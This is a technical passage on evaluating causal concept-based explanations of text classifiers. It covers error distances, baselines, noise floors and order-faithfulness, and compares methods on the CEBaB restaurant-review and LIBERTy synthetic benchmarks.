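When the output is a list of five probabilities, the effect and the prediction are both lists of five numbers, and the evaluator has to choose how to measure the distance between them. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Write ‖Δ‖ for the length of the effect, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then

$$\mathrm{L2} = \lVert \Delta - e \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{Cos} = 1 - \frac{\Delta \cdot e}{\lVert \Delta \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{ND} = \big|\, \lVert \Delta \rVert - \lVert e \rVert \,\big|$$

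The cosine distance is 0 when the prediction points in the same direction as the effect, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposite. It ignores size. The difference of norms, ND, ignores direction. L2 responds to both, as a little algebra makes explicit:

$$\mathrm{L2}^2 = \mathrm{ND}^2 + 2\,\lVert \Delta \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert\, \mathrm{Cos}$$

For the lobster review, the effect of a terrible lobster on the invented classifier's output was (+0.28, +0.37, −0.02, −0.45, −0.18), a vector of length 0.67. Three predictions of this effect would score as follows.

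| Prediction | Cosine | L2 | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true effect | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| The true effect with every sign reversed | 2 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Zero | undefined | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The reversed prediction gets a perfect score on the difference of norms, although it implies that a terrible lobster would improve the rating. Abraham and colleagues recommend choosing the distance based on whether the direction or the size of the effect matters more for the intended use. If the goal is to explain a prediction to a restaurant owner, an error in direction is probably more serious than an error in size.

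All three distances treat star ratings as unordered categories. Suppose an edit moves a probability of 0.3 from five stars to one star, which lowers the mean rating by 1.2 stars. One method predicts that the probability moves to two stars (a drop of 0.9) and another that it moves to four stars (a drop of 0.3). Both predictions are at L2 distance 0.42 from the true effect. An evaluator who cares about the size of the error in stars should also compare mean ratings.

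Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances as one error score. This makes tables easier to read, but it can give a lot of weight to errors that hardly matter. Suppose a concept has an effect of length 0.02 on some text and a method predicts an effect of the same length in the opposite direction. The cosine distance is 2, the L2 distance is 0.04 and the difference of norms is 0, so the mean is 0.68. The method that predicted half the true effect of the terrible lobster has a mean of only 0.22, although its L2 error is more than eight times as large. This happens because L2 and the difference of norms shrink with the size of the effect, while the cosine distance doesn't.

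### A method that always predicts zero

If a method always predicts zero, its L2 distance and difference of norms both equal ‖Δ‖ for each input, so its score on either measure is the mean size of the true effects. This is a useful baseline because it requires no computation and contains no information about the model. If another method has a higher mean L2 distance, an analyst would do better on that measure by assuming that no concept has any effect.

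A method that always predicts zero has no cosine distance, because the formula divides zero by zero. An evaluator could count it as 1, the average for a prediction with a random direction.

Abraham and colleagues use a random baseline, the difference between two random probability vectors. On L2 distance, this baseline is easier to beat than a method that always predicts zero, because its predictions average to zero and the mean distance from a fixed point to a set of points is never less than the distance to their centre. On the difference of norms, the random baseline can beat the always-zero method, since its predictions may have about the same norm as the true effects.

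The always-zero score also helps to compare results across models. An L2 error of 0.30 is 55% below this baseline for a classifier whose effects have a mean length of 0.67. For a classifier that hardly reacts to any concept, with a mean effect length of 0.05, the same error is six times the baseline. A low error alone may only mean that the explained model ignores the concepts.

### Noise in the reference effects

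The reference effect for a review depends on one particular edited text, and another editor would have written something else. Suppose the output is a single number again, and the reference equals the true individual effect plus noise η with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². If the noise is unrelated to the method's predictions, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(e - \widehat{\Delta})^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(e - \Delta)^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

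A method that predicted every true effect exactly would still have an average squared error of σ². In the earlier example about wording, the standard deviation was 0.25 stars, so no method could be expected to have a root mean squared error below 0.25 stars. The ICaCE-Error is not squared, and its lowest expected value in that example is about 0.20 stars if the noise is normally distributed.

The floor makes good methods look more alike than they are. If two methods have true errors of 0.10 and 0.20 stars, their measured errors are 0.27 and 0.32. The first method has half the true error of the second, but its measured error is only 16% lower. More data would make the ranking of the two methods more certain but would not remove this effect.

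With the cosine distance, the floor depends on the size of the effect. For single numbers, this distance is 0 if the signs agree and 2 if they differ. With a true effect of 0.05 stars and the same noise, the reference has the wrong sign 42% of the time, so a perfect method scores 0.84 on average, while random guessing would score 1. With an effect of 0.50 stars, a perfect method scores 0.05.

An edit by a second person could serve as an explanation method, with the classifier's output on that edit as the prediction. That prediction is also noisy, so its error would be about 1.4 times the floor. Averaging the outputs over several such edits would bring the error closer to the floor. An evaluator could estimate the floor for a given classifier from the double edits in *CEBaB*.

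#### Methods that share the editors' habits

If a method makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the edits, its predictions are correlated with the noise, and the expected squared error falls by 2 Cov(*e*, η), which can bring it below σ². Suppose crowdworkers tend to write blunter complaints than real diners, which lowers every reference effect by 0.2 stars. A method that predicted what diners would have written would have an error of 0.2 stars on every review, while a language model that wrote as bluntly as the crowdworkers would have none.

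Toker and colleagues object to human-written references. They argue that people and language models both make small edits to the original text, so comparing a method with human edits measures how well it imitates human editing. The objection is strongest for short, simple texts, where there are few ways to make the edit. However, a human edit is still evidence of what a diner might have written, and there is no exact reference for real reviews.

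In the synthetic datasets of Toker and colleagues, the reference has no noise of this kind. An explanation method still can't always reach an error of zero, because its input is the text without the background terms. In the earlier example, a diner reported good food and good service, and the service would have stayed good after a bad meal with a probability of 45%. If the rating would fall by one star in that case and by two stars otherwise, the best prediction on squared error is a drop of 1.55 stars, with a root mean squared error of 0.50. A better explanation method would not remove this error, because the text doesn't determine which drop would occur.

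### Ranking concept changes

Some explanation methods return importance scores on a scale of their own, which an evaluator can't compare directly with changes in probability. Gat and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that uses only the order of the scores. If *S*(*C*<sub>1</sub>) and *S*(*C*<sub>2</sub>) are a method's scores for two concept changes, the method is order-faithful when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S(C_1)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[S(C_2)\right] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

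where the expectation runs over the datasets that the method might receive. They argue that a faithful explanation must meet this condition. If a method ranks experience above gender in a hiring model, but gender has the larger effect on the model's output, then the method has misdescribed how the model reaches its decisions.

They also prove that a method which uses only the texts, the concept labels and the model's outputs can fail the condition. Suppose a classifier reacts to the phrase "we'll be back", which appears exactly in the reviews that praise the food. In one world, good food makes diners write the phrase. In another, people who are celebrating order better food and also write the phrase, whatever they think of the meal. The data are identical in both worlds, so the method returns the same ranking. But changing the food has a large effect on the classifier's output in the first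 world and none in the second. If the effect of the service lies between the two, the method must rank food and service wrongly in one of the worlds.

They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof assumes that the error in the model's output on these approximate texts averages to zero, which makes the estimated average effects, and therefore their ranking, correct. The result depends on this assumption, which can fail. In the example, a language model that removes the good food from a review must also either keep or remove "we'll be back". The wrong choice produces errors that all go in the same direction, so they don't average to zero. Gat and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in a medical example, where a language model may misestimate how often a milder cough would also mean a milder sore throat.

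Order-faithfulness allows comparison between methods with different scales, but a method can rank effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong. Suppose experience has an effect of 0.31 and gender an effect of 0.30. A method that scores them 100 and 1 is order-faithful, although its scores imply that gender hardly matters. A method that estimates them at 0.30 and 0.31 is not, although each estimate is off by only 0.01. Order-faithfulness is necessary for a perfect explanation, but many good approximations lack it.

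The definition also ranks effects by their signed values, so a change that lowers the output by 2.0 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1. A user who wants to know which concept matters most has to rank absolute values instead.

### Ranking for one input and for all inputs

Toker and colleagues turn the criterion into a score for individual inputs. For a text and two possible concept changes, they subtract one reference effect from the other, do the same with the two predictions, and count how many entries have the same sign:

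$$\mathrm{OF}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}\left(\Delta^{(1)}_k - \Delta^{(2)}_k\right) = \operatorname{sign}\left(e^{(1)}_k - e^{(2)}_k\right)\right]$$

*K* is the number of classes, and the superscripts refer to the two changes. In the next table, one change to the lobster review makes the lobster terrible and the other makes the waiter friendly. All the numbers are invented.

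| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect, terrible lobster | +0.28 | +0.37 | −0.02 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| True effect, friendly waiter | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.15 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Difference | +0.29 | +0.43 | +0.13 | −0.47 | −0.38 |
| Predicted effect, terrible lobster | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Predicted effect, friendly waiter | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
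| Difference | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The signs agree for every rating except three stars, so the score is 0.8. Random predictions would score about 0.5. The final score is an average over texts and over pairs of changes. The dataset of nurse interviews has 439 test texts with three changes each. This gives 1,317 comparisons for more than 1,300 pairs of changes that could occur in the same text, which is enough to compute an overall average but not to score any particular pair.

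This score compares different changes to the same text, so it doesn't test whether a method finds the texts that respond most strongly to a given change. A method that predicts the same effects for every text can do well, as long as the order of the changes is similar across texts. If bad food lowers the rating more than noise does in almost every review, a method that ranks the two changes in that order will score highly even if it misses all the variation in the effect of noise. The score also can't distinguish between Methods A and B in the earlier example, because that example involved only one concept change. To find out whether a method identifies the most responsive texts, an evaluator could fix one change and check whether the method ranks the texts in the right order.

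The global version of Toker and colleagues' score measures how well a method's ranking of whole concepts matches a reference ranking by importance. To calculate a concept's reference importance, they compute the average effect of each change of the concept over all test inputs, add up the absolute values of that effect's entries, and average these sums over all changes of the concept. Seven concepts form 21 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers the score by about 0.05.

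A method can rank concepts correctly for most single inputs and still get the global ranking wrong. Suppose that in 90 out of 100 reviews, bad food lowers the predicted rating by 0.1 stars more than bad service does, while in the other ten, bad service lowers it by 2.0 stars more. A method that always ranks food first is right for 90% of the reviews. But on average, bad service lowers the rating by 0.11 stars more, so the method's global ranking is wrong.

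The reference ranking averages effects over inputs before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects cancel there too. The words "lively and loud" moved every review by more than a quarter of a star, but their average effect was 0.01, so they would rank below a concept that moved every review by 0.05 stars in the same direction. An explanation method that correctly reported the larger individual effects of "lively and loud" would score lower for doing so.

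## Experiments with counterfactuals written by people

Before *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022), researchers had mostly compared explanation methods on synthetic texts. This benchmark started from 2,299 real reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking website OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited these reviews, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Each edit had to change one thing, such as making the review negative about the food or removing any opinion of it, and keep everything else the same.

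Five workers then labelled each text for food, ambiance, service and noise, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the target concept matched the editor's goal, and 88% of the texts had a majority star rating. These checks can't detect changes to anything besides the four concepts and the rating. Many editors rewrote much of the review, and the distribution of the number of changed characters, as a share of the longer text's length, had peaks at 0.28 and 0.77.

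Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. There are 9,768 such pairs, of which 3,505 concern food and 1,613 concern noise.

All versions of a review go into the same training, development or test split. If any version lacks a majority label, the whole group goes into training. Explanation methods are therefore tested only on reviews whose versions all have a majority label, and these are probably easier to interpret than the average review.

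The training data come as an inclusive set of 11,728 texts and an exclusive set of 1,755, which has one text from each group of related texts. Abraham and colleagues trained the classifiers they wanted to explain on the exclusive set, because a classifier that had seen several versions of one review could learn the concept effects by comparing them. They used the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and an LSTM, an older type of network. They trained versions of each classifier to predict two, three or five classes, and trained each version five times. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which has a maximum of 1. With five classes, BERT scored 0.70 on the test reviews, and training on the inclusive set would have raised this only to 0.73.

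### Average effects on people and on BERT

The pairs give average effects on both the human ratings and the classifier's predictions. The table shows the effect, in stars, of changing each concept from negative to positive. The "via unknown" columns add the average effect of removing a negative mention to the average effect of introducing a positive one.

| Concept | Human ratings, direct | Human ratings, via unknown | BERT, direct | BERT, via unknown |
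|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 2.39 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues concluded that BERT had captured the real effects of the concepts. This is fair for the direct effects of food and noise, but BERT's direct effects for service and ambiance are 45% and 37% larger than those in the human ratings.

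For a review with all three versions, the direct effect and the effect via unknown are equal, because the rating of the middle version cancels out. In the human ratings, the two average effects differ by 0.23 to 0.55 stars. The averages must therefore cover different reviews that respond differently. This is indirect evidence of heterogeneity, but it doesn't show which feature of the reviews is responsible.

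The published averages don't show how much the effects vary between reviews. The standard deviations reported for BERT's averages, at most 0.04 stars, measure variation between the five training runs.

### Scores on individual effects

Abraham and colleagues compared each explanation method's predictions with the measured individual effects. Their matching baseline, Approx, looks for another review with the required concept labels and uses the classifier's output on it. The table gives the ICaCE-Error for BERT on the test reviews. Lower is better, and "Norms" stands for the difference of norms.

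| Method | L2, three classes | Cosine, three classes | Norms, three classes | L2, five classes | Cosine, five classes | Norms, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
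| ConceptSHAP | 0.94 | 1.21 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

They called it remarkable that most methods could not beat such a simple baseline. The S-Learner is the main exception. With five classes it has the lowest L2 error for all four classifiers, and with three classes it predicts the direction of BERT's effects better than the baseline. INLP's small lead on cosine distance with five classes is within the variation between training runs.

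The information each method uses partly explains these results. The baseline and the S-Learner use the requested change and the labels of all four concepts, which a separate model predicts from the text. CONEXP uses only the requested change. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP use neither, so they give the same result whether the review is supposed to become negative about the food or stop mentioning it.

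CONEXP also has the disadvantage of predicting the same effect for every review. Suppose a classifier puts all its probability on one rating for each review, and bad food lowers one review from five stars to three and another from three to one. Both reviews lose two stars, but the changes in the probabilities of one to five stars are (0, 0, +1, 0, −1) and (+1, 0, −1, 0, 0). The best single prediction for both is their average, (+0.5, 0, 0, 0, −0.5), which has an L2 error of 1.22 on each review. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.41. A method that estimates the average effect exactly therefore improves little on predicting no change, even when the effect in stars is the same for every review.

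The baseline does best on the difference of norms except in two cases on GPT-2, where the S-Learner ties with it for three classes and beats it by 0.01 for five. This makes sense because the baseline predicts the difference between two real outputs of the classifier, so its predictions tend to be about as large as real effects. A regression that averages over many reviews tends to predict smaller changes.

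INLP's good cosine score with five classes is surprising, because INLP only estimates the effect of removing a concept. But removing praise for the food and replacing it with a complaint both lower the rating, so an estimate of one effect often has the right direction for the other. The estimate would be too small, however, which may be why INLP has one of the worst scores on the difference of norms. Abraham and colleagues suggested that INLP also does well because it works on the explained model itself, while CausaLM trains a new one. On GPT-2, however, INLP's cosine distance is 1.00, the same as for random predictions.

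ConceptSHAP's predictions for BERT with three classes point away from the true effect more often than towards it. Reversing the sign of every prediction would lower the cosine distance from 1.21 to 0.79, which is better than random but worse than the baseline. Abraham and colleagues left the cause for further analysis.

### Predictions close to zero

With three classes, TCAV has almost the same L2 error as the S-Learner, but its cosine distance is 1.00. A possible explanation, inferred from the published scores, is that its predictions are close to zero for nearly every review. TCAV's L2 error (0.56) and difference of norms (0.55) are nearly equal. They can only be exactly equal if the prediction points in exactly the right direction or if either the prediction or the true effect is zero. The cosine distance rules out the first possibility, and the true effects are clearly not zero for most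 reviews.

We can estimate the size of the predictions with the earlier formula that links the three distances. Treating the average scores as if they came from one review gives

$$0.56^2 - 0.55^2 \approx 0.011 \approx 2\,\lVert \Delta \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert$$

where Δ is the true effect and *e* the prediction. The two lengths also differ by about 0.55, so the true effect has a length of about 0.56 and the prediction a length of about 0.01. This is only a rough calculation, because an average of squares is not the square of an average.

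Such small predictions are plausible because TCAV returns a derivative, and nothing connects the size of a derivative to the effect of rewriting a sentence.

If this reading is right, a method that always predicted zero would have an L2 error of about 0.56 for BERT with three classes, the same as the S-Learner and close to the best error, 0.54. With five classes its error would be about 0.82, close to the matching baseline and CONEXP but worse than the S-Learner. For GPT-2 and the LSTM with five classes, it would beat the matching baseline. With two classes, its error for BERT would be about 0.31, but the matching baseline's is 0.19, so the matching baseline is clearly informative there.

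CausaLM shows the same pattern on the LSTM. With three classes, its L2 error is 0.53, its difference of norms is 0.52 and its cosine distance is 1.00. It has the lowest L2 error of any method on that classifier, possibly because it predicts almost no effect.

Abraham and colleagues did not test an always-zero method, so none of this is a direct measurement. Anyone with the benchmark could run that test in a few minutes. Until someone does, the cosine scores are better evidence that the S-Learner, CONEXP and the matching baseline predict something real, because a method that always predicts zero can't get a good cosine score.

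### Noise in the human edits

The earlier finding that most double edits differ by at most one star covers only 132 of the 176 pairs, because in the other quarter at least one text had no majority rating. When Abraham and colleagues instead compared the mean of the five ratings, which uses all 176 pairs, most of the differences were small.

These differences also include disagreement between raters, since two groups of five people might rate the same text differently. The double edits may therefore overstate the noise from editing. The test reviews may also be less noisy than the double edits, because every group with a missing majority went into the training set.

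Merging the star ratings into three or two classes reduces the disagreement between double edits, so the five-class scores are probably the noisiest. But merging also discards real effects. In the human ratings with two classes, changing the noise concept from negative to positive has an average effect of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single pair can be badly wrong without affecting these summaries much. One pair in a random sample from the development set is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The first editor had to make the ambiance negative and the second had to hide it. Raters gave the texts one star and five stars, so the benchmark records that hiding the bad ambiance raised the rating by four stars, while the average for this change is 0.91. The second editor reversed the diner's whole opinion, so an explanation method that predicted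 a modest improvement would receive a large error for this pair.

### CausaLM's earlier test on averages

Abraham and colleagues did not score any method on average effects, so their results don't contradict earlier evidence that some methods estimate averages well. The clearest case is *CausaLM*, which Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) designed to estimate averages and tested on them. They trained BERT-based classifiers on tasks for which they could make the counterfactual texts automatically.

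Their first test used product and movie reviews, with the use of adjectives as the concept. A program made each counterfactual by deleting every adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". They acknowledged that this may leave some sentences ungrammatical and captures only part of what adjectives contribute to a text.

The second test used 33,738 sentences, built from 42 templates, about people who feel angry, sad, afraid or joyful. A program changed a person's gender by replacing the name and pronouns, and changed the race by replacing the name with one more common in another group. Nobody has to guess what else should change in such sentences, so the reference effects are much cleaner than those from human edits of restaurant reviews, but the sentences are less realistic.

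For each concept, Feder and colleagues made three versions of the data with an increasing correlation between the concept and the label, to test whether a method could still estimate the concept's effect when other features of the text were also correlated with the label. For gender, the correlations were 0.001, 0.074 and 0.245. They also tried topics as a concept, but removing a topic from a review doesn't leave a sensible text, so they had no reference effects and could assess those results only qualitatively.

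They reported that CausaLM could estimate the true effect of a concept on the classifier, and that INLP tends to overestimate effects because it doesn't preserve other concepts correlated with the one it removes. On *CEBaB*, INLP has a lower error than CausaLM for BERT on L2 and cosine distance, with both three and five classes.

This reversal doesn't show that CausaLM gets averages right and individual effects wrong, because the task, the texts, the concepts and the amount of training data also changed. In the earlier study, each concept was either present or absent or had two values, while two fifths of the *CEBaB* pairs compare a positive with a negative mention, a change that CausaLM doesn't estimate. A fairer test would average CausaLM's predictions for the *CEBaB* pairs in which a concept disappears and compare the result with the average of the measured effects.

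The average in the earlier study is also a different quantity from BERT's average effects on *CEBaB*. Feder and colleagues' formal definition takes absolute values after averaging over texts, but their estimate takes them for each text before averaging. Effects of opposite sign cancel in the definition but not in the estimate, so the estimate can be larger even for a perfect method. The estimate measures how strongly the concept changes the output, but not in which direction.

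### Explanation methods that learn from edits

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses the human edits in the training data, which the methods in the first *CEBaB* comparison didn't use. Its proxy is a copy of the explained model that learns to reproduce that model's outputs on both the original and the edited review while receiving only the original.

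The input-based version receives the requested change as a marker added to the review. The hidden-state version reserves part of the network's internal activations for each concept. To change the food concept to bad, it replaces the food part with activations from another review that complains about the food.

They trained the proxies either on 19,684 pairs with human edits or on 74,574 pairs in which the second text was a different review with the right concept labels. The table gives the proxies' scores for BERT with five classes.

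| Method | Counterfactuals used in training | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | None | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| S-Learner | Human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Input-based proxy | Sampled reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Input-based proxy | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state proxy | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

If an always-zero method scores about 0.82 here, the best proxies reduce the L2 error by about 45%, compared with about 10% for the S-Learner. Giving the S-Learner the same human edits as extra training data hardly helped. Wu and colleagues concluded that the proxies' gain comes from training directly on the counterfactual outputs rather than from more data. But the S-Learner is also a much simpler model that receives only concept labels, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

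The proxies classify reviews about as well as the model they explain, so they can also replace it, which makes the explanations more accurate. The hidden-state proxy for GPT-2 had an L2 error of 0.41 when it explained the original classifier and 0.36 when it explained its own outputs.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, to rewrite each review, and then ran the explained model on the result. For the LSTM, the L2 error was 0.49 when the prompt contained human edits and 0.76 when it contained sampled reviews, about the same as for an always-zero method. With human edits in the prompt, GPT-3 did better than the hidden-state proxy on the LSTM (0.49 against 0.54) and slightly worse on GPT-2 (0.43 against 0.41).

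Human edits were consistently better training data than sampled reviews, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the edits' higher quality. But the edits used for training and testing come from the same project, with the same instructions and some of the same workers, so some of the advantage may come from the proxy learning how these workers edit rather than how the concept affects the model.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether a model could identify individual workers from their texts. A RoBERTa model trained to recognise which of the ten most active workers had written a text was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that workers have little personal style that a model could exploit. But the test couldn't detect a habit that all the workers share. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by using texts from a known causal model as references.

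### Rewriting, matching and missing concepts

A proxy must be retrained for every model it explains. Gat and colleagues wanted methods that work for any model, so they compared language-model rewriting with several kinds of matching on *CEBaB*. They tested all 24 concept changes and explained five models, including two large language models that rated the reviews without training on them.

Rewriting gave the best explanations. Their own matching method, which uses rewritten texts to learn which reviews count as similar, beat all the other matching methods, including the best method from the original *CEBaB* comparison. Averaging over several matches or several rewritten texts improved every method they tested. We would expect this if much of the error comes from the wording of a single counterfactual text. It also means that the original matching baseline, which used one random match, could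 have been stronger.

Gat and colleagues then built a similar benchmark for stance detection, where a model decides what position a text takes on topics such as abortion or climate change. GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals. The results were similar, so the findings are less likely to depend on restaurant reviews. However, the new benchmark may favour rewriting, because language models wrote both the references and the explanations and may edit text in the same ways.

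All of these methods need labels for the concepts that matter. To test what happens when some labels are missing, Gao and Chen hid one or two of the four *CEBaB* concepts from the explanation methods. Their method, MCCE, compensates by computing additional variables from the text that are uncorrelated with the observed concepts. It then fits a linear model to the observed concepts and the additional variables.

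With two concepts hidden, MCCE's L2 error for BERT was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for the S-Learner and 1.01 for the input-based proxy. Its cosine distance was 0.56, compared with 0.64 for the S-Learner and 0.60 for the proxy. MCCE performs about as well as the proxy without needing edited reviews for training. With one concept hidden, the S-Learner's L2 error fell to 1.10, while the errors of MCCE and the proxy stayed close to 1.

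These numbers can't be compared with the earlier ones. The matching baseline has an L2 error of 1.52 for BERT here, compared with 0.81 in the original paper. Its error on a pair is the distance between the classifier's outputs on the matched review and on the edited review, because the output on the original review cancels out. Two lists of probabilities are at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so an average of 1.52 means the outputs were not probabilities. Gao and Chen probably used the raw class scores, which their derivation also uses.

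They also explained Llama 3, a larger language model. With one concept hidden, MCCE did clearly better than the proxy, with a cosine distance of 0.51 against 0.57. But the scores of the matching baseline, the S-Learner and the proxy in this comparison are identical to those for RoBERTa, including the standard deviations. All three methods also did worse than with two concepts hidden, when they had less information. This looks like a copying error, so MCCE's advantage here is uncertain.

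*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses the *CEBaB* reviews for a different purpose, to test conformal sets for models that first predict the concepts and then infer the rating from them. A conformal set is a list of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The reviews are hard for this approach because many combinations of concept labels are compatible with the same overall rating. For example, a review can get two stars because the food was terrible or because everything else was.

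## Experiments with counterfactuals from a known causal model

Researchers who create the inputs themselves can also create the counterfactual versions instead of estimating them. Goyal and colleagues did this in 2019 with images of coloured bars in which colour and orientation were strongly correlated. The network made the same prediction for the original and recoloured version of each image, so the individual and average effects of colour were zero. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0 on this biased data but a score of zero when red and green were equally common in both classes, so the score of 1.0 came from the correlation.

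They also trained a generative model, for cases where nobody can edit the images directly. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code and a colour into an image. One estimate of the average effect draws random codes and decodes each in both colours. The other encodes a particular image and decodes its code in the opposite colour, so it can also give an effect for that image. The table compares both estimates with the true average effect for four other mixtures of colours.

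| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True average effect | Estimate from random codes | Estimate from given images | CONEXP | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The estimate from random codes is close to the truth in every row. The estimate from given images, which individual effects require, is about half the true effect in two rows and almost none of it in the last. Perhaps the code of an image retains some information about its original colour, so the decoder doesn't fully change the colour.

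The table gives only average true effects. An average of 0.58 could mean that recolouring moves every prediction by 0.58, or that it reverses 58% of the predictions and leaves the others alone. The same limitation applies to the paper's other three image experiments, which used coloured handwritten digits, pictures of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, and photographs of celebrities. For the celebrities, the paper also shows two single images. Removing the eyeglasses lowered the predicted probability of "woman" by 0.48 in one photograph and by 0.02 in the other. This gap may come from the classifiers rather than the photographs, because each photograph went to a different classifier. One classifier was trained on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses, and the other on data in which the shares were 60% and 40%.

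### How LIBERTy produces its texts

Toker and colleagues apply the same idea to texts of more than 300 words. Their benchmark, *LIBERTy*, has three datasets, each with its own structural causal model.

| | Nurse interviews | Symptom posts | Job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the explained model predicts | No violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended |
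| Concepts | Gender, age, race, years of nursing, licence, department, seniority | Dizziness, light sensitivity, facial pain, weakness, fever, nasal congestion, headache | Gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering, certificates |
| Counterfactual pairs | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |
| Average length in words | 351 | 311 | 313 |

Each causal graph has eight or nine variables, including the predicted label. The graph for the nurses comes from a 2004 study of violence against nurses in Minnesota. The concepts determine the label in the interviews and the job applications, but in the symptom posts the disease determines the symptoms.

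A program draws the value of each concept from an equation. For an applicant's education, which runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), the equation is

$$E = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{round}\left(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\right)\right)\right)$$

Here *R* is race, coded from 0 to 3, *A* is the age group, coded from 0 to 2, and *G* is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. The noise term ε<sub>E</sub> is normally distributed with mean 0.35. For a Hispanic woman (*R* = 1) in the middle age group (*A* = 1) with a noise term of 0.5, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she had been a man, the sum would have been 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. With a noise term of 0.2, the two sums are 1.0 and 1.4, which both round to 1, so the degree stays the same.

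Among women of this race and age group, about 40% would have had a higher degree if they had been men, and none would have had a lower one. So the individual effects differ between applicants with identical measured features, even though the equation only adds up its terms before rounding. Education also influences work experience, certificates and the other qualifications, so these can change too.

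To vary the texts, the benchmark adds two recorded noise variables, a persona and a template. The persona is three invented details about the person, such as a hobby or a family anecdote. The template gives the text its structure. For the symptom posts and the job applications, the templates come from real texts (1,310 Reddit posts and 342 personal statements). Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the personas and most of the templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote each text from the concept values, the persona and the template, without access to the causal graph.

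To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates the others with the same noise terms, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. Most test texts get three such changes, chosen at random.

The two texts in a pair still differ in incidental ways. In one published example, the only concept changed is the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium. The original statement says the applicant persevered despite her background. The new one drops this and adds that she has led teams and made clients' brands more visible. The measured effect of socioeconomic status therefore includes the classifier's reaction to all these differences. This follows from the definition, but no explanation method could predict such additions from the original text.

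### What readers thought of the texts

Thirteen graduates rated a sample of 349 single texts and 312 pairs. On scales from 1 to 5, the texts averaged 4.79 for coherence, 4.85 for fluency and 4.92 for consistency. The graduates also rated whether the same person could have written both texts in a pair if only the stated concepts had been different, and the average was 4.44.

The job applications were the weakest dataset. Readers could find or infer 84.7% of the intended concept values in these texts, compared with 97.9% in the interviews and 100% in the symptom posts. The pairs also scored lower for plausibility, at 4.07. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive information when it writes.

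The reference effect is still correct when a text omits a concept's value, because it is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two texts, whatever they contain. But the omission matters when interpreting a low effect. If the text never mentions an applicant's race, the explained model can't respond to it, so a low effect doesn't show that the model would ignore race if the text mentioned it.

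### Scores for single inputs and for whole concepts

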